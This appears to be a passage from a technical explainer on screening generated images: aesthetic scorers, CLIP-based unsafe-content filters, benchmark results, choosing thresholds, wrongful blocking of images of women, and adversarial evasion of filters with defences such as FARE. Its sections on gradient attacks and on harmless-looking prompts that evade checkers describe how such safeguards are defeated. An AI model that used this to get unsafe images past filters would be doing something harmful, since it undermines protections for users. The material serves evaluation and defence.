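The LAION predictor overrated AI-generated pictures, anime and some casual snapshots, while ArtiMuse and UniPercept overrated black-and-white photographs. The lead of Baidu's model is probably somewhat inflated, because the same team designed the test and collected the model's training judgements the same way. Many of the annotators came from Chinese art schools, so the model's scores may also reflect their taste in place of another group's.

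The finding about anime doesn't necessarily contradict Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that the LAION predictor mostly measures photorealism, because the two teams tested very different pictures. A predictor can give realistic paintings higher scores than abstract ones and still overrate polished anime compared with ordinary photographs.

Baidu's team also changed how the score is used, sorting their images into 10,000 categories and sampling higher-scoring images more often within each one. An image of an Egyptian statue is then compared mainly with images of other statues rather than sunsets. This only partly protects low-scoring subjects, because categories with higher aesthetic scores also get more weight overall.

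### A check before fixing a cut-off

A builder can find most of these problems on a sample, before discarding anything. The sample sizes below are suggestions.

1. Have a child-protection organisation's hash lists applied to the whole collection first. Staff should not open or search for suspected abuse images themselves, and they should report any matches.
2. Score a random sample of about a million of the remaining pairs, and save the scores without removing anything.
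3. For several possible cut-offs, calculate the pass rate for each caption language, website country, type of picture and identity word, and divide it by the overall pass rate. Compare identity words only within one language. With 400 images in a group and a pass rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so rare groups need a larger sample.
4. Repeat the calculation for combinations that matter, such as women in captions about work. OpenAI's overall word counts gave little hint of what had happened to "a ceo".
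5. Apply the filters one after another and record the pass rates after each, since a group that loses a little at every stage can lose a great deal in total.
6. Mix 200 images from just above the cut-off with 200 from just below it, leaving out anything flagged as unsafe. Ask people who don't know the scores which ones the filter should remove. If they can't tell the two sets apart, the cut-off is discarding images for no visible reason.
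7. If a group passes at less than about 80% of the overall rate, try a looser cut-off, a separate cut-off for each type of picture, or OpenAI's reweighting. Then train two small generators, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data from which known illegal material has been removed, and compare their pictures for prompts that don't specify who should appear.

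## Screening generated images for unsafe content

A generator can still make unsafe images after its developers have filtered the training data, so many services also run a safety checker on each finished image. Two common designs start from the image's CLIP embedding. One compares it with a list of unsafe concepts, and the other feeds it to a small classifier trained on labelled images.

### A list of unsafe concepts

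The first design is the checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, describe how it works. ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work".) CLIP turns the finished image into an embedding u. The program compares u with 17 stored text embeddings t₁ to t₁₇, one for each unsafe concept, and blocks the image if any cosine exceeds that concept's threshold θ:

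$$\max_k\,\big[\cos(u, t_k) - \theta_k\big] > 0$$

The user then receives a black image. Each concept needs its own threshold because the same CLIP cosine may be ordinary for one word and unusual for another. The numbers below are invented.

| | "nude" | "sex" | "porn" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | |
| People on a beach | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.13 | passes |
| Sexually explicit photograph | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 | blocked |
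| Bloody wound | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | passes |

The image of the wound passes the filter, however gruesome it is, because no concept on the list resembles it. The real checker stores its concepts only as embeddings, without the words, so researchers had to reverse-engineer its list. They found that it also omits violence and gore, though it covers sexual content.

This design needs no training, and a developer can add a concept by writing a phrase and choosing a threshold. But each added concept brings more false alarms. If each of 17 concepts wrongly matches 0.12% of safe images, and the errors don't overlap, the checker blocks about 2% of all safe images. Some harms are also hard to express as a phrase that CLIP can match. Raw CLIP captures little about how the things in a picture relate to each other, so it may not distinguish a knife cutting bread from a knife threatening a person.

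### A small classifier on CLIP features

In the second design, developers leave CLIP unchanged and train a small model to predict from the embedding whether an image is unsafe. The simplest version is linear:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot u + b)}}$$

The detector that LAION released with LAION-5B has three layers instead of one, so it can learn more complicated boundaries between safe and unsafe images. Leu and colleagues report that its developers trained it on about 242,000 examples. NVIDIA still includes the model in its data-curation software, under the name *NSFW Classifier*.

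Q16, another widely used classifier, looks more like the first design. It compares the image with two text embeddings, t₊ for morally acceptable pictures and t₋ for objectionable ones. But these embeddings don't correspond to any words. The developers adjusted them until they separated labelled photographs. If all the embeddings have the same length, Q16 flags an image when

$$u \cdot t_- > u \cdot t_+ \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u \cdot (t_- - t_+) > 0$$

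which is a linear classifier with w = t₋ − t₊ and b = 0.

OpenAI's output classifier for DALL·E 3 combines a frozen CLIP image encoder with a small model that predicts whether an image is "racy", meaning that it contains nudity or sexual content. OpenAI first labelled the training images by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt, but unsafe prompts often produced safe images. It then corrected many labels with a Microsoft image-moderation service, after checking 1,024 images by hand to choose a cut-off for the service's scores.

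The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive, probably because a single embedding has to summarise the whole image. To fix this, OpenAI pasted racy images onto harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area. It also made copies with a harmless patch in the same place, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting that something had been pasted in. When the classifier runs, it scores three overlapping crops of each picture and keeps the highest score.

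On a test of 64 difficult images, many with small offensive areas, the first version of the filter caught one and the final version caught 50. The pasted examples accounted for ten of the 49 additional images caught, and the three crops for nine. Most of the rest came from better training settings and cleaner labels. The false alarm rate on a separate test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

A classifier built on CLIP embeddings can recognise only what its labels cover and what the embeddings retain. LAION's detector was trained mainly to recognise sexual images, while Q16's developers designed it to detect harm, degradation and similar subjects, but not sexual content.

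### UnsafeBench

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *UnsafeBench*. They used 158 phrases related to 11 kinds of unsafe content to search LAION-5B for photographs and Lexica, a gallery of mostly Stable Diffusion pictures, for generated images. Three of the researchers labelled the results, which left 10,146 usable images, 40% of them unsafe. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), so even a perfect classifier would have disagreed with some labels.

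They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table shows F1 scores for detecting sexual content. MultiHeaded is a set of linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings, trained on generated images. NudeNet is an image classifier built without CLIP. The last two are general vision-language models.

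| Classifier | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The two checkers that developers used most did worse on generated images. MultiHeaded, which was trained on such images, did better on them. Qu and colleagues found that many of the misclassified images were in an artistic style or were grids of four or nine small images. To test whether these features caused the errors, they restyled unsafe photographs as oil paintings or arranged copies in a grid. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grids larger, though the test used only 17 original photographs.

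Other kinds of content were harder to detect. For hateful images, Q16 had the best overall F1 score, 0.533, and GPT-4V scored 0.423. GPT-4V missed fewer hateful images than Q16 (14% versus 31%) but wrongly flagged more safe ones (43% versus 17%). Both missed some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

Qu and colleagues also trained new linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings for all 11 categories. On held-out UnsafeBench images, the classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.859, well above GPT-4V's 0.717, so CLIP's embeddings contain much of the information needed to identify unsafe images. But on five other datasets the linear classifiers averaged 0.752 and GPT-4V averaged 0.830, which shows that a small classifier can fit one collection of images very well and do much worse on another.

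In the last part of the study, Qu and colleagues tested robustness by taking images that each classifier had labelled correctly and changing every pixel value by at most 0.01. Some changes were random, while others followed the classifier's gradient, either in one step (FGSM) or in up to 100 steps (PGD and DeepFool). The table shows how often the label on generated images stayed correct.

| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
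|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 99.9% | 35.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| LAION detector | 99.9% | 45.1% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| Q16 | 99.9% | 31.3% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| MultiHeaded | 99.9% | 47.4% | 0.1% | 15.7% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| LLaVA | 95.9% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 46.9% |

Random noise of this size almost never changes a CLIP-based classifier's decision, so it isn't a problem in ordinary use, but an attacker who has the classifier's weights can nearly always change the decision with a deliberate alteration of the same size. Qu and colleagues summarise robustness as the average of the four columns, which gives the Stable Diffusion checker 35.5%. Leaving out the random noise result lowers the average to 14%.

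### How many unsafe images get through

For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) held a public competition to find prompts that seemed harmless, such as a request for people lying in red paint, but made a generator produce unsafe images. Five professional raters then checked each of about 1,500 submitted images. The researchers also ran the Stable Diffusion checker and a proprietary set of seven classifiers on these images. The set flagged an image if any of its classifiers put the probability of harm above 50%.

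| | Stable Diffusion checker | Seven proprietary classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images flagged | 40% | 86% |
| Safe images flagged | 4% | 13% |

Quaye and colleagues point out that the checker focuses on sexual content and will probably miss other harms. At least three raters marked 769 of the images as sexually explicit, but the checker flagged only about 430 unsafe images of any kind, so it must also have missed more than 40% of the sexual images. Artistic style may be one reason, since the words most strongly associated with these submissions included "art" and the names of popular illustrators.

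The images were probably harder than average, because participants chose them and the generators already had some safety filtering. The 40% figure is therefore better evidence about unusual prompts than about everyday use.

In a smaller and more recent test, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*) gave seven newer generators prompts meant to produce unsafe content. Two people labelled a random sample of 400 of the images and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images. A later CLIP-based classifier, which Qu and colleagues call MultiHeaded, matched on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%.

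The ranking is useful, but an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many images were unsafe. If 41% had been unsafe, a program that passed every image would also have scored 59%.

Leng and colleagues also used OpenAI's service to measure the share of images that were still unsafe after screening by an NSFW detector. For one set of short unsafe prompts, screening reduced the share of unsafe images from the generator Bagel from 47% to 27%. For three other generators, more than half of the images were still unsafe after screening.

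### Newer moderation systems

Replacing the old checker with a newer system helps, but not for every kind of content. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) used a language model to turn news captions into unsafe prompts. They used five open models to generate images from both the original captions and the unsafe prompts, and eight people rated a balanced sample of 1,500 images. The researchers then tested OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's open model ShieldGemma, using a cut-off of 0.5.

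The table lists each system's recall and its AUC, the probability that the system gives a random unsafe image a higher score than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Content | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 30.4%, 0.92 | 70.7%, 0.83 | 20.1%, 0.50 |
| Violence | 68.6%, 0.94 | 63.4%, 0.81 | 37.2%, 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 14.9%, 0.95 | 64.9%, 0.71 | 58.5%, 0.68 |
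| Hate speech | 4.3%, 0.49 | 6.8%, 0.53 | 56.0%, 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 8.2%, 0.47 | 0.0%, 0.49 | 31.7%, 0.46 |

Recall is low in these results either because the cut-off is too high or because the system can't tell unsafe images from safe ones. OpenAI's service caught only 15% of the self-harm images, but its AUC of 0.95 means that it usually scored them above safe images, so a lower cut-off would catch many more. For stereotypes, all three systems performed at chance level, so no cut-off would help. Giakoumoglou and colleagues write that the systems' limitations persist at every cut-off, which is true for stereotypes but not for OpenAI's results on sexual content, violence or self-harm.

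Two of the researchers' choices also lowered the results. They counted mildly unsafe images as unsafe, and they used the highest score from any category because OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no specific category for hate speech or stereotypes.

The low recall for sexual content is consistent with the 89.2% agreement that Leng and colleagues found. About 12% of the 1,500 images were sexually explicit, and OpenAI's service raised almost no false alarms. Its labels for that category therefore matched people's on about 91% of the images, even though it missed 70% of the explicit ones.

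For all five generators, the preference models ImageReward and an updated HPSv2 gave higher average scores to images made from the violent prompts than to those made from the original captions. Scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that either model penalises gore, so using one to choose the best of several outputs does not replace a safety check.

### When few images are unsafe

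In all these tests, unsafe images were far more common than they are likely to be in everyday use. This matters because precision depends on how common they are. If π is the share of images that are unsafe, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate on safe images, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi)F}$$

Suppose a service produces 10,000 images, of which 1% are unsafe, and its checker flags 40% of the unsafe images and 2% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented but plausible. Leu and colleagues found that the Stable Diffusion checker flagged 1.1% of 11,685 harmless photographs without people and a larger share of one set of photographs with people.

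| | Unsafe images | Safe images |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Blocked | 40 | 198 |
| Passed | 60 | 9,702 |

The checker misses 60 unsafe images and wrongly blocks 198 safe ones. Only 40 of the 238 blocked images are unsafe, a precision of about 17%. If 30% of the images were unsafe, the same checker would have a precision of 90%. Good precision on a benchmark is therefore little reason to expect good precision in a working service.

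### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more unsafe images and blocks more safe ones. The best compromise depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If a missed image costs C_miss and a wrongful block costs C_block, blocking is the better choice when the probability p that the image is unsafe satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing an unsafe image is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the service should block any image whose probability of being unsafe is above 1/21, or about 5%.

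A classifier's score is often not this probability, even when it lies between 0 and 1. Consider a classifier whose scores are accurate on data with 40% unsafe images, used in a service where 1% are unsafe. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the original data. To correct for the difference, the developer multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two base rates:

$$9 \times \frac{0.01/0.99}{0.40/0.60} \approx 0.14$$

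These odds correspond to a probability of about 12%. In this service, the 5% limit corresponds to a score of about 0.77. The correction assumes that the safe images are of the same kind in both places, and that the unsafe images are too. That is doubtful when a classifier trained on photographs is applied to generated images.

Setting the threshold on labelled images from the service itself is therefore safer. Reviewing only blocked images measures the filter's precision but not its recall, which also depends on how many unsafe images passed. In the example, 60 of the 9,762 images that passed are unsafe, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 of them at random would find about six. Checking more of the images just below the threshold finds more unsafe ones for the same effort, but the developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating recall. Each kind of content needs its own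 threshold and recall figure, because good results on nudity can hide poor results on violence in a combined figure.

A classifier may also wrongly block few images because it lets more nudity through overall. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) compared three NSFW classifiers on artworks. The one that censored the fewest was more permissive towards nudity in general, not better at distinguishing art from pornography. Developers should compare classifiers at the same recall, because otherwise they may choose the one that misses the most unsafe images.

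Using two classifiers in sequence can improve both numbers. Suppose the CLIP-based checker in the example runs with a lower threshold that catches 90 of the 100 unsafe images but also flags 990 safe ones. A larger model then checks only these 1,080 images. If it recognises 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the service blocks 81 unsafe images and about 20 safe ones. The result would be worse if both models make the same mistakes. In 2024, Qu and colleagues paid about $20 to classify 1,000 images with GPT-4V. At that price, checking only the flagged images would have cost about $22, compared with $200 for checking every image.

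A service can also replace a flagged image instead of just blocking it. When the classifier for DALL·E 3 flagged an image, OpenAI's system generated a new one from the same prompt, using the classifier to steer it away from racy content. With this and other safeguards, 0.7% of a set of innocent-looking but risky prompts still produced such content. This figure may be too low, because OpenAI's evaluations relied on output classifiers, and steering by a classifier can produce images that the classifier accepts but people would still consider racy.

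### Wrongful blocking of images of women

Leu and colleagues tested whether filters wrongly block images of some people more often than images of others. They ran the Stable Diffusion checker, LAION's detector and an older image classifier on two sets of ordinary photographs, with about 7,600 images of women and 15,100 of men. They treated every photograph as safe, so any flag counted as an error.

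All three classifiers wrongly flagged images of women more often than images of men. The largest gap, 17.9 percentage points, was for LAION's detector on photographs collected automatically from the web. Its overall error rate on that set was 7.5%, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 19% of the images of women and 1% of the images of men. On photographs without people, it made one error in 11,685 images. Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing something ordinary, such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Maps of the pixels that contributed most to the errors often highlighted women's faces.

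The size of the bias is less certain. The gaps were smaller on the other set of photographs, and the web collection probably contained more pictures that people would consider borderline. If more of those pictures showed women than men, part of the gap comes from the content rather than the classifier. Content probably does not explain the whole gap, though, given the evidence from faces and everyday activities.

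A filter can flag generated images of one group more often than another partly because the generator depicts the groups differently. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, made 26,400 images with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that asked only for a front photo of a person with a certain race, gender and character trait. An NSFW detector flagged the women more often than the men, but the generators had also shown women with more exposed skin on the neck, shoulders and chest, whatever trait the prompt specified. Doh and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may be biased too, so the flag rates can't show how much each cause contributed. OpenAI similarly found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, especially pictures of women.

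A higher rate of blocked images of women is therefore not enough to show that the checker is biased. A developer can have people label a sample without seeing the checker's decisions, then compare how often the checker blocks images of women and men that those people labeled safe. If the rates still differ, either the checker is at fault or the safe images of women and men differ in some other way, such as clothing. The developer can test for such differences by comparing pictures of women and men that are otherwise similar.

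An overall false-alarm rate can hide a large difference between groups. In the earlier example, suppose that half of the 9,900 safe images show women and half show men, and that the checker wrongly blocks 3.5% of the images of women and 0.5% of the images of men. The overall rate is still 2%, but 173 of the 198 wrongly blocked images show women. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors but let more unsafe images through. Retraining a small classifier with many more safe pictures of women, including sports and swimwear, targets the error more directly. OpenAI used harmless patches in a similar way to train its classifier to ignore the signs of pasting.

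## Testing a safety filter against deliberate evasion

Most tests of safety filters use images that nobody has altered to evade the filter. They measure an average error rate, which is a poor guide to how the filter performs against someone searching for images it misses. Suppose a filter catches 99.6% of unsafe images, and someone submits 500 altered versions of one picture. If each version had an independent 0.4% chance of passing, there would be an 87% chance that at least one passed. A search guided by the filter's own weights needs far fewer attempts.

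### What the tester knows

An evasion test means little unless readers know what the tester had access to. Slides by Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, distinguish three levels of access, which apply to a CLIP-based filter as follows.

| Access | What the tester has | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Full | the encoder, the classifier built on it and the threshold | white-box |
| Encoder only | the encoder, but not the classifier or its labelled images | grey-box |
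| Decisions only | the filter's answers to submitted images | black-box |

Attackers often have access to only the encoder, because many companies build private classifiers on public versions of CLIP. Anyone can download LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker, so a builder has to assume that attackers have full access to them.

### How a small change crosses a threshold

Take a linear filter with the score s(x) = w · u(x) + b, where u(x) is the embedding of image x. Someone changes the image to x′, and the total change in pixel values, measured as the length of the vector x′ − x, is at most ε. Then

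$$|s(x') - s(x)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|u(x') - u(x)\| \;\le\; \|w\|\, L\, \varepsilon$$

The first step holds because a dot product can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths. In the second step, L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in the embedding to the change in the pixels.

A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each value by 8/255, or about 3%, is hard to see, but the Euclidean length of the whole change is 12.2. Suppose ‖w‖ is 2 and an unsafe image scores 0.5 above the threshold. If L is 0.01, the score can move by at most 2 × 0.01 × 12.2 = 0.24, so the filter still blocks the image. If L is 0.1, the limit is 2.4, and the bound no longer rules out a change that takes the score below the threshold. Only a search can show that such a change exists.

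Random changes rarely come near this limit because their effects on the score mostly cancel out. If all 150,528 values affected the score equally, changes that all pushed it in the same direction would move it about 388 times as far as random changes typically do.

Part of CLIP's sensitivity comes from its preprocessing, which divides pixel values by about 0.26, while many other models divide by 0.5. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) calculates that this alone raises the worst-case bound by a factor of 1.91. The Lipschitz constant L for the whole encoder is harder to find. Most CLIP encoders are transformers, and *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) describes finding tight bounds for transformers as a significant challenge.

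### The same search as reward optimisation

Training a generator on a score and evading a filter are both searches for images that a scorer misjudges. An over-sensitive encoder makes both searches easier, although a person evading a filter has to stay close to a particular picture and reward training has to stay close to what the generator can produce.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its CLIP embedding matched that of a photograph. Across 100 photographs, the cosine similarity between the two embeddings averaged 0.99, but the resulting images looked like noise, and their similarity to the photographs under a different encoder, DINO, was only 0.07. When the researchers repeated this with a CLIP encoder trained to resist small changes to its input, the photographs'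 subjects, colours and even small lettering became recognisable, and the DINO similarity rose to 0.43.

Such an encoder might therefore also make a better reward. Croce and colleagues leave that to future work, but *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a classifier in a similar way, then uses its gradients to guide image generation. This kind of training, like RSA-FT, is unlikely to correct a scorer's broader faults.

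### Training an encoder to resist small changes

The method is adversarial training, in which a program looks for the most harmful small change to each training image and teaches the model to withstand it. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, adapted it to CLIP under the name FARE. Their loss for an image x is

$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2$$

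Here φ is the image encoder being trained, φ_orig is the original encoder, and δ changes each pixel value by at most ε. For each image, the program searches for the δ that moves the embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered image, then adjusts the weights of φ to reduce that distance. The method needs no labels and does not change the text encoder. Two passes over ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

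An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked images to the correct ImageNet category. This can distort how the encoder represents other content, including the content a safety filter needs to detect. In one test by Croce and colleagues, a detector built on a TeCoA encoder recognised 79.0% of unaltered explicit images, compared with 92.2% for FARE and 91.6% for ordinary CLIP.

FARE stays close to the original embeddings but doesn't reproduce them exactly. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the CLIP score of an image and a text changes by at most

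$$\frac{2\,\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|}$$

If an embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, the score can change by up to 0.1. That is a large change for a CLIP score, so a builder who swaps in the new encoder should set the filter's thresholds again.

The table shows the loss in accuracy at naming what ordinary images show. The last column gives accuracy when testers with full access changed each pixel value by up to 4/255.

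| Encoder | ImageNet | 13 other datasets | 13 others, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 71.8% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| with FARE, ε = 4/255 | 62.6% | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| with FARE, ε = 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| with FARE, ε = 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

Some losses in ordinary accuracy are larger than the average. On a set of satellite photographs, the ViT-L/14 encoder's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4% even with the milder training. But FARE raised the ConvNeXt-B encoder's ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 90.6% on the task of choosing which of two images people would find more similar to a third.

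Work from 2026 suggests that ImageNet is too narrow for this training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that training on a classification dataset weakens the encoder and limits how well its robustness transfers to other images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared several robust encoders and found that those whose adversarial training began with image-text pairs from across the web resisted attacks better than those trained only on ImageNet. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average gain of 6.4% over FARE when attacks change the image by at most 1/255.

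### A robust detector for unsafe images

Croce and colleagues then tested whether a robust encoder makes a robust filter. Their detector compares an image with a pool of labelled pictures, 500 for each class, and gives it the label of the most similar one, without a trained classifier. They built one version on ordinary CLIP and one on the same encoder after FARE fine-tuning, and compared both with LAION's detector.

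The testers had access only to the encoder and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. They tried to make each detector label explicit images as safe and safe images as explicit. The table gives the share of images that each detector still labelled correctly.

| Detector | Safe, unaltered | Unsafe, unaltered | Safe, altered | Unsafe, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
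| Nearest neighbour, ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, robust CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION and robust CLIP combined | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence for adversarial training, because the two detectors differ only in how their encoders were trained. The method also worked in a similar test with pictures of guns, where the robust detector recognised 92.4% of the altered images and the ordinary one 9.9%.

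The LAION detector's accuracy on unsafe images was 28.2% when the classifier was kept secret from the testers and 0% when they had full access, so secrecy gave it only modest protection. Croce and colleagues report no full-access test of the robust detector, so its 82.8% accuracy should be compared with the 28.2%, not the 0%.

The combined detector flags an image if either of its parts does. To estimate its accuracy on altered images, Croce and colleagues attacked each part separately and counted an unsafe image as caught if at least one part withstood its own attack. They call the result a lower bound, since a real evader needs a single altered image that passes both parts. The bound holds only against attackers with the same access and no better search method. The LAION detector would add almost nothing against someone with full access to it, so the combination would catch about as many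 altered images as the robust detector alone.

Combining the detectors also raises the share of ordinary safe images wrongly flagged, from 1.8% with the LAION detector to 10.4%. In a service that produces 9,900 safe and 100 unsafe images, the combination would wrongly block about 1,030 images instead of 178, and would catch hardly any more unsafe ones unless someone is trying to evade the filter. Croce and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for cleaning a training set, where no user is waiting for an image. A public service might use the combination only for uploads from new or suspicious accounts.

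The combined detector also labelled only 9.3% of the altered safe images correctly, so someone could get other people's acceptable pictures removed by making small changes to them.

### What a sound evaluation includes

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write that most papers proposing defences against adversarial attacks "are quickly shown to be incorrect", largely because the evaluations were too weak. Testers need to know how a defence works and adapt their attacks to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey written for defenders, says that results from testers who don't adapt are of very limited use.

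A weak search for evasions can make a filter look strong, so the search itself needs checking. Croce and colleagues ran three checks on their image-similarity task. Accuracy fell to zero when they allowed large enough changes, which showed that the search worked. Extending the search from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by at most half a point, so 100 steps were enough. A search without gradients found no further failures, which made it unlikely that the model seemed robust only because its gradients were uninformative. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) lists a one-step search outperforming a many-step one as another warning sign. These checks matter even more for defences that adapt to each image, because no standard test fits them all.

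Evaluators should also test images changed by ordinary editing, since people crop, compress and resize pictures, or photograph them from screens, without trying to evade a filter. Hendrycks and Dietterich showed in 2019 that accuracy on clean images poorly predicts accuracy on altered ones, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026). Evaluators can run the same labelled images through the filter before and after each kind of edit and count the decisions that change. The test should also include images with added text, because text can change what a CLIP model detects in a picture.

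A second filter helps most when it uses a different image encoder from the first, because two filters that share an encoder are likely to fail on the same images. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on images altered to mislead another vision-language model, which had the same CLIP encoder but a different language model. LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 on ordinary images to 25.5 on the altered ones. With a FARE encoder in place of the original, LLaVA scored at least 108.8 on the same altered images.

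A second filter needs to be tested on images altered to evade the first, even when the first is robust. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that image alterations developed on adversarially trained models mislead other models more often than those developed on ordinary models.

Some alternatives use signals other than the finished image's content. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) detects sexual content while the image is still being generated, and was right 93.8% of the time on a balanced set that included prompts designed to evade filters. It can't screen uploaded images because they are already finished. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) detects attacks using CLIP's sensitivity to tiny deliberate changes, which shift the embedding in ways that a program can recognise. Both methods need to be tested by people who know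 about them and try to evade them.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that existing evaluations are too coarse and should include worst-case probes. For a filter, the report should give more than one overall figure and at least separate results by the kind of content, the attacker's level of access and the size of the change to the image. Teams can develop much of the test on harmless stand-ins, as in the experiment with guns, to reduce the number of explicit images they handle.

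### What a guarantee covers

Even a good evaluation shows only that the testers failed to get past the filter. A certified defence proves that no change below a certain size can succeed. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, do this for CLIP by adding random noise to many copies of an image and averaging the embeddings. The averaging limits the encoder's sensitivity, which is otherwise so hard to calculate. If the total change is at most ε, the cosine between the original embedding and the averaged embedding of the altered image is at least

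$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1, \qquad S = \frac{1 + \text{average cosine under noise}}{2}$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average cosine compares the embeddings of the noisy copies with that of the clean image. If this average is 0.8 and σ is 0.5, the guaranteed cosine is 0.57 for a change of 0.25 and 0.22 for a change of 0.5.

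Xia and colleagues made the guarantees much stronger by adding a small denoising network in front of CLIP and another network that corrects the embedding. They could then guarantee a cosine above 0.5 for 94.3% of images at a total change of 0.25, for 37.2% at 0.5 and for 0.8% at 0.75. These changes are very small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, a total change of 0.5 alters each value by a third of one step on the usual 255-step scale, whereas Croce and colleagues' testers could use eight steps. Calculating the guarantee required 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

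Even with a guaranteed cosine, an altered image can still cross the filter's threshold if the original was close enough to it. In a test of matching photographs to captions, CLIP chose the right caption for 56.1% of unaltered images. Xia and colleagues could guarantee the right choice for at most 16.8% of images at a change of 0.25, because many of the captions were nearly alike. With 50 well-separated ImageNet categories and a trained classifier, the guarantee covered 79.0% of images at the same size of change.

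No current defence guarantees protection against changes as large as those in Croce and colleagues' test, let alone against cropping, redrawing or added text. Adversarial training can make evasion with changes of that size harder, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. Both adversarial training and defences with guarantees only help a filter make the same decision when an image is altered. If a filter passes violent pictures because nobody trained it to recognise violence, a robust version will still pass them.

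## Testing a scorer for demographic bias

Two equally good pictures can get different scores because of who is in them. When developers use the scores as a reward or a filter, this difference affects which people a generator shows and how it shows them. Auditors look for this bias in three main ways.

| Method | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing counterfactual images (matched pictures that differ, as far as possible, only in one attribute, such as perceived race or gender) | whether pictures of one group score higher | clothing, lighting or jewellery that changes along with the group |
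| Editing one attribute within a picture | how the score responds to that edit | flaws that the editing introduces |
| Optimising images for a high score | how the people in them change | the generator's own habits, and errors in labelling the results |

### Comparing counterfactual images

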